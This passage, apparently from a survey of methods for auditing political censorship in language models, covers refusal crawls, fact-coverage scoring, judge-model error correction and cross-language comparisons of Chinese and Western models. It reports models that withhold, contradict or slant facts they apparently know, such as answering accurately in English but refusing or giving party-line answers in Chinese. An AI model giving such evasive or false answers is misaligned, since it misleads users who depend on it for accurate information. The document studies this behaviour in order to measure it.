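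The method also detects only refusals, so it treats R1's slogans about Taiwan as answers. A model that answered every sensitive question with a fluent slogan would look unrestricted, so finding its restrictions requires a way to score the answers. The crawler cannot determine whether a developer intended a refusal or whether training for one subject accidentally spread to another. Having to use prefilling is a smaller problem, at least with downloaded weights.

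### Lists from outside the model

Auditors can take topics from opinion polls, encyclopaedias or censorship records instead of depending on what a model can name. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) combines 401 research topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, with 20 topics that are heavily censored on the Chinese web, and matches them to 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Every two weeks, the system asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text of each page, and DeepSeek also receives a Chinese translation. A separate test runs the pages through OpenAI's moderation filter.

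Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. DeepSeek blocked the sensitive Chinese topics at high rates, but OpenAI's systems did not. Repeating the test also exposed changes that no company had announced. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material related to Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion medication in early September. Texas legislators passed a bill on the medication at about the same time, but the timing alone doesn't show a connection. A crawl or a benchmark run in July would have missed both changes. Downloaded weights do not change, so repeated testing matters most for hosted services and for new releases of open-weight models.

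The repetition task makes results easy to compare, but it has drawbacks. In the first run, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals cited the text's length, so Dai and colleagues later shortened such texts and tried again. DeepSeek's refusals were often "Content Exists Risk" errors, which suggests they came from its serving filter. More importantly, a model may repeat a text on a subject it would refuse to discuss, just as R1 summarised and translated articles on subjects it otherwise censored. The low refusal rates in the monitoring study are therefore weak evidence that the models discuss these topics openly.

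Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) describes a benchmark that Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published on 28 September 2026. The benchmark directly asks models 967 hand-picked questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and separates balanced answers from official positions, evasions and refusals. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. A crawler might detect many of those refusals, but it would count the official positions as ordinary answers.

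Aleph Alpha sells what it calls sovereign AI to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in making Chinese competitors look bad. Jarvis AI notes that the company published its method and sample answers, which lets others check the results. People chose all 967 questions because they already knew the subjects were sensitive, which is a greater limitation for finding new topics than the commercial interest.

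Two of Aleph Alpha's own findings show what such a list can miss. When asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 gave a fairly balanced account but ended by defending China's approach to governing the internet. A list confined to Chinese subjects would not include that question. The company also found the party line in 17% of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia. An auditor who tested only Chinese models would have missed this. Aleph Alpha attributes these answers to about 3,500 training examples, out of 9.3 million, that were written by DeepSeek and Qwen models. That is possible, since Naseh and colleagues passed on a restriction with only 30 examples, but it remains an interpretation.

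Outside lists, such as records of what officials censor, can also suggest restrictions that a model does not have, so the auditor still has to test each topic on the model. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked models from several countries hundreds of politically sensitive questions. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and said the violations were extensively documented.

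An audit that draws its questions from one kind of list can miss restrictions on other kinds of topic. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models about political figures, so they could easily miss a restricted event or policy with no famous person attached. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* uses a much broader source, generating questions from a full downloadable copy of Wikipedia, partly to find out what else might be censored. However, restricted subjects may be rare in such a broad source. If a model restricted one article in every thousand, a random sample of 500 articles would include none of them about 61% of the time.

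### How many topics remain unfound?

An auditor can roughly estimate how much the first search missed by running a second one. The calculation comes from ecology, where researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones appear in a second catch. The numbers below are made up for illustration and do not come from a real crawl.

Suppose two crawls of the same model find 40 and 30 refused topics, with 24 in common. The first crawl found 24 of the 30 topics in the second, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the topics the model refuses, the total is 40 / 0.8 = 50. In general, the estimate is

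*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of topics in the two crawls and *m* is the number in common. Together the crawls found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different topics, so about four remain. The standard error is roughly three, which means that a true total of 55 would not be surprising even if the method's assumptions held.

The main assumption is that finding a topic in one crawl makes it no more likely to appear in the other. Two crawls of the same model will usually violate this, because both depend on what the model can name. Suppose the model also refuses 20 topics that it never lists. Neither crawl finds them, so the estimate stays at 50, although the true total is 70.

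The estimate can also be far too low when crawls can find every topic but some topics are much harder to find than others. Suppose a model refuses 80 topics, and each crawl has a 90% chance of finding any one of 40 easy topics and a 10% chance of finding any one of 40 hard ones. On average, each crawl finds 40 topics, and two crawls share about 33, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is then about 49 topics, which is 31 too few.

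Mistakes in matching topics can instead raise the estimate. If one crawl lists "June Fourth" and the other "Tiananmen protests", an auditor who treats them as different topics will count too little overlap. Recognising only 20 of the 24 shared topics in the first example would raise the estimate from 50 to 60.

The auditor can reduce the shared blind spots by making the two searches as different as possible, for example by crawling in another language or changing where the supplied words go. An outside list is a better second search because it can include subjects that the model cannot name, as long as the auditor tests its topics with the same six requests and threshold. Some bias will remain, since famous subjects such as Tiananmen Square are likely to turn up in both searches.

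## How is an omission measured when the model does answer?

Recent models in Alibaba's Qwen family tend to answer sensitive questions with the party line instead of refusing them, so a crawler would miss the restriction. Frank gave successive Qwen models 16 politically sensitive prompts in Chinese, one accusatory and one provocative for each of eight topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the answers on Frank's steering scale, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (party propaganda). A 2 means a mild lean towards the party, and a 4 means strong party framing that dismisses criticism.

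| Model | Release | Refusals out of 16 | Average steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 (6.2%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 (0%) | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 (0%) | 5.00 |

By 2026, the answers from Alibaba's models had reached the top of the steering scale, but an auditor who counted only refusals would conclude that Alibaba had lifted its restrictions.

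The exact figures deserve little weight, because a single prompt moves the refusal rate by about six points. The models also differ in size, and the averages leave out refusals, so each model's average covers a slightly different set of prompts. Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate of zero depends on what counts as a refusal, since two of its answers were short stock statements that Gemini also tagged as resembling refusals. Steering also didn't simply replace refusal, since the oldest model already answered 15 of the 16 prompts, with an average score of 4.33. Frank calls the trend suggestive, which seems right, but the safer conclusion is that a model can refuse no prompts and still steer heavily.

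Searching answers for set phrases such as "I'm sorry" misses omissions. *Refusal Steering* (2025) therefore uses a judge model with twelve categories of refusal, including deflection, omission and state-aligned narratives. Its "refusal rate" covers far more than open refusals, so it isn't comparable with Frank's.

### Counting the facts in an answer

A steering score describes the slant of an answer but doesn't identify what is missing. *Fact coverage* does, by checking the answer against a list of relevant facts. Casademunt and colleagues built and used their 90-question test as follows:

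1. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Tibet, Falun Gong and COVID-19. The instructions asked for indirect wording where possible, because models are more likely to refuse a question that names a sensitive topic.
2. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 (false) to 100 (correct), with 50 for a refusal. The team kept the 100 questions with the lowest averages, subject to limits for each topic, and set 10 aside for tuning its methods.
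3. GPT-4.1-mini's answers supplied the reference facts, through the extraction and checking described earlier. The team kept only politically sensitive claims, about 17 per question.
4. The model under test answered each question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash first picked out complete refusals, a category that here includes replies that only change the subject. It gave every other answer an honesty score from 0 to 100 and marked each fact as mentioned, missing or contradicted. A vague statement counts as missing, and only an explicit conflict counts as a contradiction.

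One question is when Li Hongzhi left China and where he settled. The reference facts include that he left in 1996, settled in the United States and founded Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. If those were the only three facts, the reply "in 1996, for the United States" would answer the question perfectly but score two thirds. Fact coverage penalises short answers and weights background details the same as essential facts, so a score means little without a comparison. Even GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the facts, mentions only 82% of them in an average answer.

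| Model | Honesty score | Facts mentioned | Answers that contradict a fact | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (reference) | 94.0 | 82.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 42.8 | 44.9% | 36.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 42.1 | 48.3% | 36.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, reasoning off | 17.2 | 14.1% | 45.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, reasoning on | 14.2 | 13.3% | 44.8% | 20.8% |
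| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 | 25.4% | 43.8% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15.3 | 14.8% | 37.6% | 16.1% |

With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B leaves out or contradicts 55% of the facts, compared with 18% for the reference model. The 37-point difference is a better measure of the problem than the 55%, although some of it may reflect weaker knowledge or shorter answers. Turning reasoning on makes little difference to Qwen3-32B. The same comparison is less informative for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning even when the researchers try to switch it off. Its much lower scores may also be partly due to its smaller size, as the team acknowledges.

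Two models with the same coverage can fail in different ways. An average answer from either DeepSeek-R1-0528 or Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking mentions about 14% of the facts. When the team pooled each model's ten answers to a question, 49% of the facts appeared in none of DeepSeek's answers. For 25% of the facts, DeepSeek's answers contradicted the fact more often than they stated it. For the Qwen model with reasoning off, these figures were 30% and 44%. DeepSeek's main failure on these questions is omission, while the Qwen model's answers more often contain false statements. Finding out whether a model knows the facts missing from its answers requires other methods that try to elicit them.

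The choice of questions makes the test unsuitable for estimating prevalence. The scoring rule in step 2 also affected which kinds of failure the test includes. A question that Qwen3-32B always refused would average 50, while one that it always answered falsely would average close to 0 and was much more likely to be selected. GPT-4.1 was instructed to ignore omissions, so a true but badly incomplete answer could score close to 100. The test therefore probably contains few questions on which omission is the only failure. This suited the team, which wanted to study falsehoods, but an auditor interested in prevalence should score a random sample of all 960 questions for coverage.

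The team picked questions that Qwen3-32B answered badly, which should have put that model at a disadvantage. The other Chinese models still did worse, so the selection of questions does not explain the difference.

### Other ways to score an answer

CAISI checks answers against a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points rather than a list of facts, and reports the average percentage of talking points that a model's answers align with. Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI calls highly censored in Chinese, scored about 26% in that language. A model that endorsed one of four talking points on every question would score only 25%, so a low score doesn't mean that endorsements are rare. The measure complements fact coverage. A vague answer scores low on both, while an answer that lists the main facts and then defends the government can score high on both.

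*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measures omissions without a reference list. A judge model compares the tested model's answers to the same type of request about a left-wing and a right-wing topic, and looks for unequal treatment such as cherry-picked facts or missing background. The method is therefore useful for subjects on which nobody has compiled a reference, but the judge must rely on its own knowledge to identify what an answer left out.

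When the task is to summarise a document, the document can serve as the reference. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) alters one fact in the source text and measures how much this changes the likelihood of an existing summary. If the likelihood hardly changes, the summary probably doesn't depend on that fact, which suggests that the summary omits it. An open question like the one about Li Hongzhi has no source text, so checking the answer for omissions still requires a fact list.

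### Is a model's visible reasoning a sound reference?

A reasoning model outputs its reasoning as well as its answer, and an auditor can compare the two. Qiu and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1 through DeepSeek's own service in February and March 2025. They asked it in Chinese to comment on their 646 censored topics and on 20 ordinary ones, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal. Twelve of the censored topics produced no answer, only four error messages and eight blank replies.

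For topics that received an answer, the researchers divided the number of topic words in the answer by the number in the reasoning. Seventy-two topics scored zero because none of their topic words appeared in the answer. They make up 11.1% of the 646 topics, or 11.4% of the 634 that received an answer. None of the 20 ordinary topics scored zero, but that sample is too small to rule out a similar rate. Failures were most common on legal institutions, politics and history, and there were none on technology or the environment.

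This score is crude because an answer can discuss a protest in detail without using the expected words, or repeat the protest's name without saying what happened there.

In a second comparison, the team tried to capture more of the content by giving R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 as a prompt and treating the result as the answer R1 should have given. Among the 286 topics about specific events, "transparency" appeared in the expected answer but not the real one 52 times. On broader topics, R1's real answers used "innovation", a common word in the party newspaper *People's Daily*, more often than the expected answers in 49 cases and less often in 17.

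These word counts are weak evidence of suppression. The words most often missing from the real answers included "comment", "dimension" and "objective". V3 may have used them because it was commenting on the reasoning it had been given, rather than answering the original request. The researchers compiled the word lists only for sensitive topics, so they can't show whether the same words are also missing from answers on ordinary topics. V3 also has political restrictions, so its expected answers may omit some of the same facts.

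Visible reasoning is most useful when it contains a correct fact that the answer lacks. The model has just written the fact down, so it is unlikely to have omitted it out of ignorance. It may still have left the fact out for an ordinary reason, such as length or relevance, so the auditor needs to check how often that happens on comparison topics.

A fact's absence from the reasoning is much less informative, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, and post-training can restrict both. On historical topics, Qiu and colleagues found that R1's answers closely matched the expected ones even though about a quarter of the prompts triggered censorship. They suggest that the reasoning may have strayed from the prompt. In Naseh and colleagues' tests, R1's censored responses usually had no reasoning to compare. An auditor can use visible reasoning to find suspicious answers, but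 measuring how much those answers leave out requires a reference from outside the model.

### How often is the judge model wrong?

Most of these measures depend on a judge model, and judge models make mistakes. Frank compared how two judge models and a human reader sorted 96 answers into eight categories, such as "wrong event", "partial factual" and "evasion". Two thirds of the answers came from models with altered activations. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human on 54% of the answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 57%. With only three categories (fabricated, not fabricated and refused), agreement rose to 87.5% for Gemini and 89.6% for Claude.

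Much of the disagreement was about evasion. The human labelled 16% of the answers evasive, Haiku 32% and Gemini 45%. The human agreed with only 14 of Gemini's 43 evasive labels. Of the other 29 answers, the human considered 15 partly factual, 7 generic filler and 6 accurate. Gemini was apparently treating incomplete answers as political evasion, which is a serious fault in a tool for measuring omissions.

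Human readers can also disagree about evasion. Frank reports their agreement as *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Two people had a kappa of 0.93 for evasion on the 96 answers but only 0.40 on a separate set of 128 answers in Chinese. On the Chinese set, their kappa was 1.0 for refusals and 0.79 for propaganda. Evasion rates are therefore less reliable than refusal rates even when people read every answer.

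Gemini also produced the steering scores for the Qwen models, so those scores may be too high. They are probably still good enough to rank models. Frank had human readers code Chinese answers from four of the models, and the share they called propaganda gives the same order as Gemini's scores:

| Model | Propaganda, according to human readers | Gemini's steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 4.33 |
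| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 78% | 3.54 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9% | 1.83 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0% | 1.08 |

This check does not include Qwen3.5, and Frank notes that nobody has compared its perfect 5.00 with human ratings.

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) reports better results for judge models. On 30 answers that might distort history, the majority vote of its judges matched the majority vote of five human raters 86.2% of the time. The human raters agreed only moderately with each other, so the paper concludes that the judges are at least as consistent as people. That comparison favours the judges, because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes. The 86.2% figure also doesn't show whether the judges' mistakes mostly raise or lower the measured rate. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), which examines language models as annotators in social science, recommends checking the error rate for each category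 against human labels instead of relying on average accuracy.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The *sensitivity* of a yes-or-no judge is the share of evasive answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other answers that it leaves unflagged. The human in Frank's comparison found 15 evasive answers, and Gemini flagged 14 of them, a sensitivity of 93%. Gemini left 52 of the other 81 answers unflagged, a specificity of only 64%.

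If the true rate of evasion is *t*, the judge's flags come from two groups. It flags a share *t* × sensitivity correctly and a share (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity) by mistake. Together these make up the observed rate:

observed rate = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *t* gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 30% of answers as evasive. The corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. Of 1,000 answers, roughly 143 would be evasive, and the judge would flag 129 of them. It would also flag 171 of the other 857, so more than half of its 300 flags would be wrong.

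The correction can also raise a rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge tends to overestimate low rates and underestimate high ones. The judge in this example switches from overestimating to underestimating at a true rate of 67%. With fewer false alarms, the switch happens at a much lower rate. In the test by Casademunt and colleagues, the judge found a contradicted fact in 3.9% of the reference model's own answers. If all of those were false alarms, and the judge caught 90% of real contradictions, the correction would raise Qwen3-32B's rate from 36.6% to 38%.

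To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a sample of the answers it labelled. A small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the 90% and 80% in the example came from 100 evasive and 100 other answers, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 24% for the true rate, even with 1,000 answers in the audit. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because most of the answers are not evasive, so the auditor should have people label more non-evasive answers than evasive ones. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between the two groups.

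The correction is unstable when the judge is weak, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. As sensitivity and specificity approach the level of guessing, the denominator approaches zero, and small errors in either number cause large changes in the result. The corrected rate can also be negative. A judge with 80% specificity should flag about 20% of answers when none are evasive, so an observed rate of 15% gives a negative result. This suggests that the specificity is wrong for this set or that the observed rate is low by chance.

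The same paper points out that using one set of human labels for several models assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on each. This is doubtful here, because Gemini's false alarms were concentrated on partly factual answers, which some models give much more often than others. Suppose two models both evade 10% of questions and the judge's sensitivity is 90% for each. If its specificity is 90% for one model and 64% for the other, the measured rates will be 18% and 41%. Mistakes can also vary by topic. In Frank's comparison, the judges almost always agreed about Tiananmen Square but often split over questions about Uyghurs. Ideally, people should label a sample for each model and language, with enough topics to reveal such differences.

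No formula can correct the results of a judge that never detects a particular kind of failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-service agents, explains that an observed rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless there are independent human data. An audit could face this problem if the judge model doesn't know the missing fact or shares the audited model's restriction. Some judges may also refuse to classify answers at all. Frank tested 20 models and found that some refused to do so on sensitive Chinese subjects, and that this could change from one version of a model to the next.

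## What do comparisons across models and languages show?

An auditor can ask other models the same question instead of compiling a list of facts. If nine models describe Tank Man and a tenth refuses, the topic itself is unlikely to be the reason, because the facts are public. The tenth model may just be smaller or decline more requests of every kind, so the auditor also asks all ten about ordinary subjects. If the tenth falls behind only on sensitive subjects, neither its size nor a general tendency to decline explains the refusal well.

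The main problem is that the reference models are not independent. Their developers collect much of the same web text, sometimes train on other models' outputs, and adopt similar safety rules. A comparison can only show how a model differs from the group, so it misses any restriction the whole group shares. For example, American models often refused to criticise authoritarian leaders in research the OECD describes, so a Chinese model that declined to criticise Xi Jinping would look normal beside them. Reference models also have their own slants. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus were more favourable to Beijing when researchers questioned them in Chinese instead of English.

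### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five from the United States. They gave each model 145 requests in the form "Please tell me about…" and repeated the full set in 100 conversations, shuffling the order each time. They marked 30 of the requests as less sensitive, including those about Xi Jinping, the Great Chinese Famine and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

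The table shows the results for Chinese prompts. Where the researchers tried several sampling settings, it shows results from the least random one. Lengths are in characters and exclude refusals.

| Model (year tested) | Refusals | Length, all questions | Length, 30 milder questions | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 337 | 422 | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 425 | 602 | 23% |
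| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | 246 | 321 | 18% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 447 | 457 | 9% |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 1% | 318 | 322 | not measured |
| Llama 2, uncensored version (2023) | 3% | 328 | 331 | not measured |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 0% | 513 | 550 | 6% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2% | 382 | 413 | 10% |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 0% | 965 | 1,102 | 8% |

The difference in refusals is large and clear. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, such as the Tiananmen protests, followed by questions about ethnic issues. The Chinese models rarely refused questions about leaders and policies.

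Pan and Xu report that Chinese models give shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals. This is weaker evidence than the averages alone suggest, because most of the difference comes from GPT-4o, whose answers were about twice as long as any other model's. Without GPT-4o, the averages are about 364 characters for the Chinese models and 385 for the others.

Comparing each model with itself is more informative. DeepSeek's answers to the full set were 29% shorter than its answers to the milder questions, Ernie Bot's 23%, BaiChuan's 20% and ChatGLM's only 2%. For the American models the drop was 1% to 12%, which gives a rough idea of how much shorter answers get simply because the other subjects are more obscure. So the first three Chinese models seem to write less about sensitive subjects even when they answer.

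An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that she was arrested. An answer with only those two facts would pass, so the measure misses most omissions. In some failures, the model disputed the question's premise. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist.

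Pan and Xu describe the Chinese models in general as less accurate, but in their regression only Ernie Bot and DeepSeek differ from GPT-3.5 by a statistically significant amount. BaiChuan's low rate of completely inaccurate answers (8%) may be misleading, because it refused most questions and so had fewer chances to be wrong. If the 8% is a share of all its responses, including refusals, about 21% of the answers it did give were completely inaccurate.

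### Training text or later restriction?

Chinese training text has gaps on these subjects, so the models might have had too little to learn from. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. If gaps in Chinese text were the whole cause, English prompts should remove most of the difference between Chinese and American models. Models generally refused less in English (except GPT-3.5, which never refused in Chinese and so could not refuse less), but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger than the difference between languages.

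This is good evidence that Chinese-language text alone does not explain the refusals. Training data could still explain them, since a developer can remove English documents too.

Pan and Xu also point out that the Chinese models refused the milder questions much less often. That makes weak technology or a general preference for caution unlikely as the main cause. The result is weaker evidence against the training-text explanation, because the researchers checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information on the 30 milder topics. Chinese training text therefore probably covers those topics well, so a model with gaps in its training data would also do better on them.

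ChatGLM may have refused only 10% of the questions because it came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. The other three Chinese models came out afterwards. But ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate, and one model is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

The form of the failures arguably suggests restrictions added later rather than gaps in the training data. A model trained on little text about a subject would be more likely to guess or write something vague than to produce a stock apology. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor, but they cannot rule out that training data is partly responsible. They queried the models through the developers' APIs, so some refusals may come from filters in the developers' services rather than from the weights.

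Lim and Röttger (2026) observe in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* that researchers know little about how models' political slant varies by language. Pan and Xu's comparison of refusals across languages does not settle this, because training text could shape the slant of an answer while post-training largely determines whether the model answers at all.

### What 14 models say about political figures

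Noels and colleagues covered more countries and languages. They analysed 156,486 responses from 14 models to the prompt "Tell me about [Person X]", covering 2,371 political figures and the six official languages of the United Nations. Refusals, which they call *hard censorship*, made up 3.3% of the responses. They measured omissions, or *soft censorship*, separately.

The two Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT, refused very often when asked in Russian. Poor language skill is unlikely to be the reason, because Russian is their main language. They also refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Both gave preset replies, which suggests that at least part of the restriction is in the service rather than the model itself. For example, when asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic and offered a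 search link.

To some extent, other models also withheld more about figures from their developers' own countries. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but often left things out, so counting only refusals would understate how much it withholds.

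To measure omissions, the team had Gemini 2.0 Flash check each description for accusations and praise, such as involvement in war crimes or support for a particular human right. If at least 80% of the models that described a person mentioned an item, leaving it out counted as soft censorship. This avoids relying on a single reference model, but has a serious weakness when several models share a restriction. The panel included three Chinese models. If there were 14 valid descriptions and all three of these models omitted an accusation that the other 11 made, only 79% would mention it, and the method would record no omission.

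This could be one reason the models agreed on an accusation or on praise relating to crimes for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, compared with 102 of 408 from other Asian countries. Noels and colleagues also warn of the opposite error. Most of the panel is Western, so the method may exaggerate omissions by other models that simply emphasize different facts. Answer length also matters, since Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude had high omission rates and gave relatively short answers.

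### One model, two languages

Comparing a model with itself in another language removes many of these problems, because the weights are the same. Frank gave GLM-Z1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Zhipu, 32 politically sensitive prompts in English. It answered all of them accurately and in detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen Square. In Chinese, it refused prompts about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Frank reports three refusals out of 16 in one place and four out of 16 in another, but either way the English answers show that the model has information on subjects it refuses to discuss in Chinese.

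Frank's other comparisons need more care because the two sets of prompts differ in tone. The English set has four versions of each question, from neutral to provocative, while the Chinese set has only the two harshest. Qwen3-8B refused four prompts in each language, which is 12.5% of the English set and 25% of the Chinese set. If all four English refusals were responses to the two harshest versions, its refusal rate on comparable prompts was the same in both languages. This problem does not affect the result for GLM-Z1, because that model refused none of the English prompts.

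Models also fail in different ways within one language. Human readers coded the Chinese answers of four models, and an answer could belong to several categories:

| Model (developer) | Propaganda | Accurate | Wrong facts | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 0% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 9% | 34% | 19% | 59% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 94% | 3% | 22% | 12% | 0% |
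| DeepSeek-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 78% | 0% | 34% | 41% | 0% |

Each row covers 32 answers but only 16 prompts. Half the answers came from a control experiment that altered unrelated activations and did not change the amount of propaganda. The rows are not fully independent either, because DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-7B by retraining a Qwen model, which may be why the two resemble each other.

A model's country of origin is a poor guide to its behaviour here. GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model, was by far the most accurate of the four. GLM-Z1, from the same developer, averaged 3.75 on Frank's five-point steering scale for its answers in Chinese, compared with 1.08 for GLM-4-9B.

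### Why silence in one language is ambiguous

A detailed, correct answer in English is strong evidence that the information is in the weights. A failure in Chinese is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the fact from English text and be unable to retrieve it when asked in Chinese, or it may write Chinese too poorly to explain it. Phi-4-mini's evasive answers could reflect such a weakness instead of a policy. The same doubt applies to some results from Noels and colleagues, in which Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic.

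The Chinese text a model learned from may also favour the official account, and the model can then repeat that account without later training to do so. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, by the Taiwanese legislator Ju-Chun Ko, reports substantive differences between Chinese and English answers about Taiwan's sovereignty across 17 models. Ko has a political interest in the question, but the finding agrees with the other studies.

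A model may also use the language of a question to guess who is asking. Ozerov, writing for the evaluation company Vals AI, tested this with system prompts that placed the model inside a company in a particular country. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when in the United States. Neither language skill nor a difference in source languages easily explains that result, because the auditor can change the stated location without changing the language of the question.

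Testing in a language that the model probably knows less well can also help show whether poor language skill explains its failures. anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes tests of Qwen3 by SpeechMap, a public research project. On topics critical of China, censorship was most thorough in Chinese, also present in English, and less consistent in Finnish. If poor language skill caused the failures, Finnish should have produced the most. The pattern fits better with a restriction learned in post-training, mainly from Chinese and English examples.

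The language gap does not always run in the same direction. Willison (2024) describes Leonard Lin's tests of an earlier Chinese model, which found over 80% fewer refusals in Chinese than in English on the same questions. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots gave almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin on about 30 topics. Those tests used chatbot services, where a filter could block the same subjects in every language. An auditor should therefore test several languages rather than assume that Chinese will always reveal the most.

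### Recent models

Ozerov's tests, published in October 2026, cover much newer models, including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They use open questions in five languages and score "pro-China lean" from −1 to +1. The Chinese models vary widely. DeepSeek's latest model often refuses political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions. Some Chinese models also openly criticise the Chinese government, and some models from other countries occasionally repeat its narratives.

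Most models gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for Chinese models than for American ones. Answers were also slightly more favourable in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, than in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Nearly the same sentence can be written in either script, so the models' language skill is a weak explanation for that difference, though the source texts in the two scripts still differ.

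Results also depended on the test set-up. Forcing yes-or-no answers sometimes changed the results substantially, and models then reasoned more about which answer the tester expected. When Ozerov ran Chinese models inside software for coding agents, they typically refused less and endorsed official positions less often. Auditing a model as a chatbot may therefore overstate how restricted it is as an agent.

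Ozerov's lean score counts agreement with official positions, descriptions that are positive from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, and support for government authority. A true statement that matches Beijing's position could raise the score, so a high score does not by itself show that an answer is false or incomplete. The measure is better for comparing slant than for finding missing facts.

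The highest recent figure comes from Interpretic AI, which tested Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-27B on Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. According to anoni.net, a judge model classed 98 of 113 answers (87%) to sensitive questions as censored. On 31 October 2026 Interpretic released its own modified version of the model, for which the figure was 4 of 113. The company therefore benefits commercially if the original looks heavily censored and its own version looks uncensored. It did not name the judge model or say whether people had checked any of the labels, and anoni.net had found no independent replication by 1 November.

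Interpretic's 87% is not comparable with the 36% that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek. Pan and Xu counted only short refusals and included milder questions, whereas Interpretic excluded those questions and used a broader judgement of censorship. Interpretic also used 113 sensitive questions, although 115 remain when the milder ones are removed by Pan and Xu's own labels. The judge flagged only 3.5% of the modified model's answers, so it was not simply classifying every answer on these subjects as censored. It may still have mistaken incomplete answers for censored ones if the original model gave more of them than the modified one. Interpretic cautions that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct, so the 3.5% is little evidence of the modified model's accuracy.

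## Does the answer change when only the sensitive detail changes?

Comparisons between models or languages change many things at once. *Counterfactual prompting* changes one detail of a request, keeps the model and the rest of the request fixed, and compares the responses to the two matched prompts.

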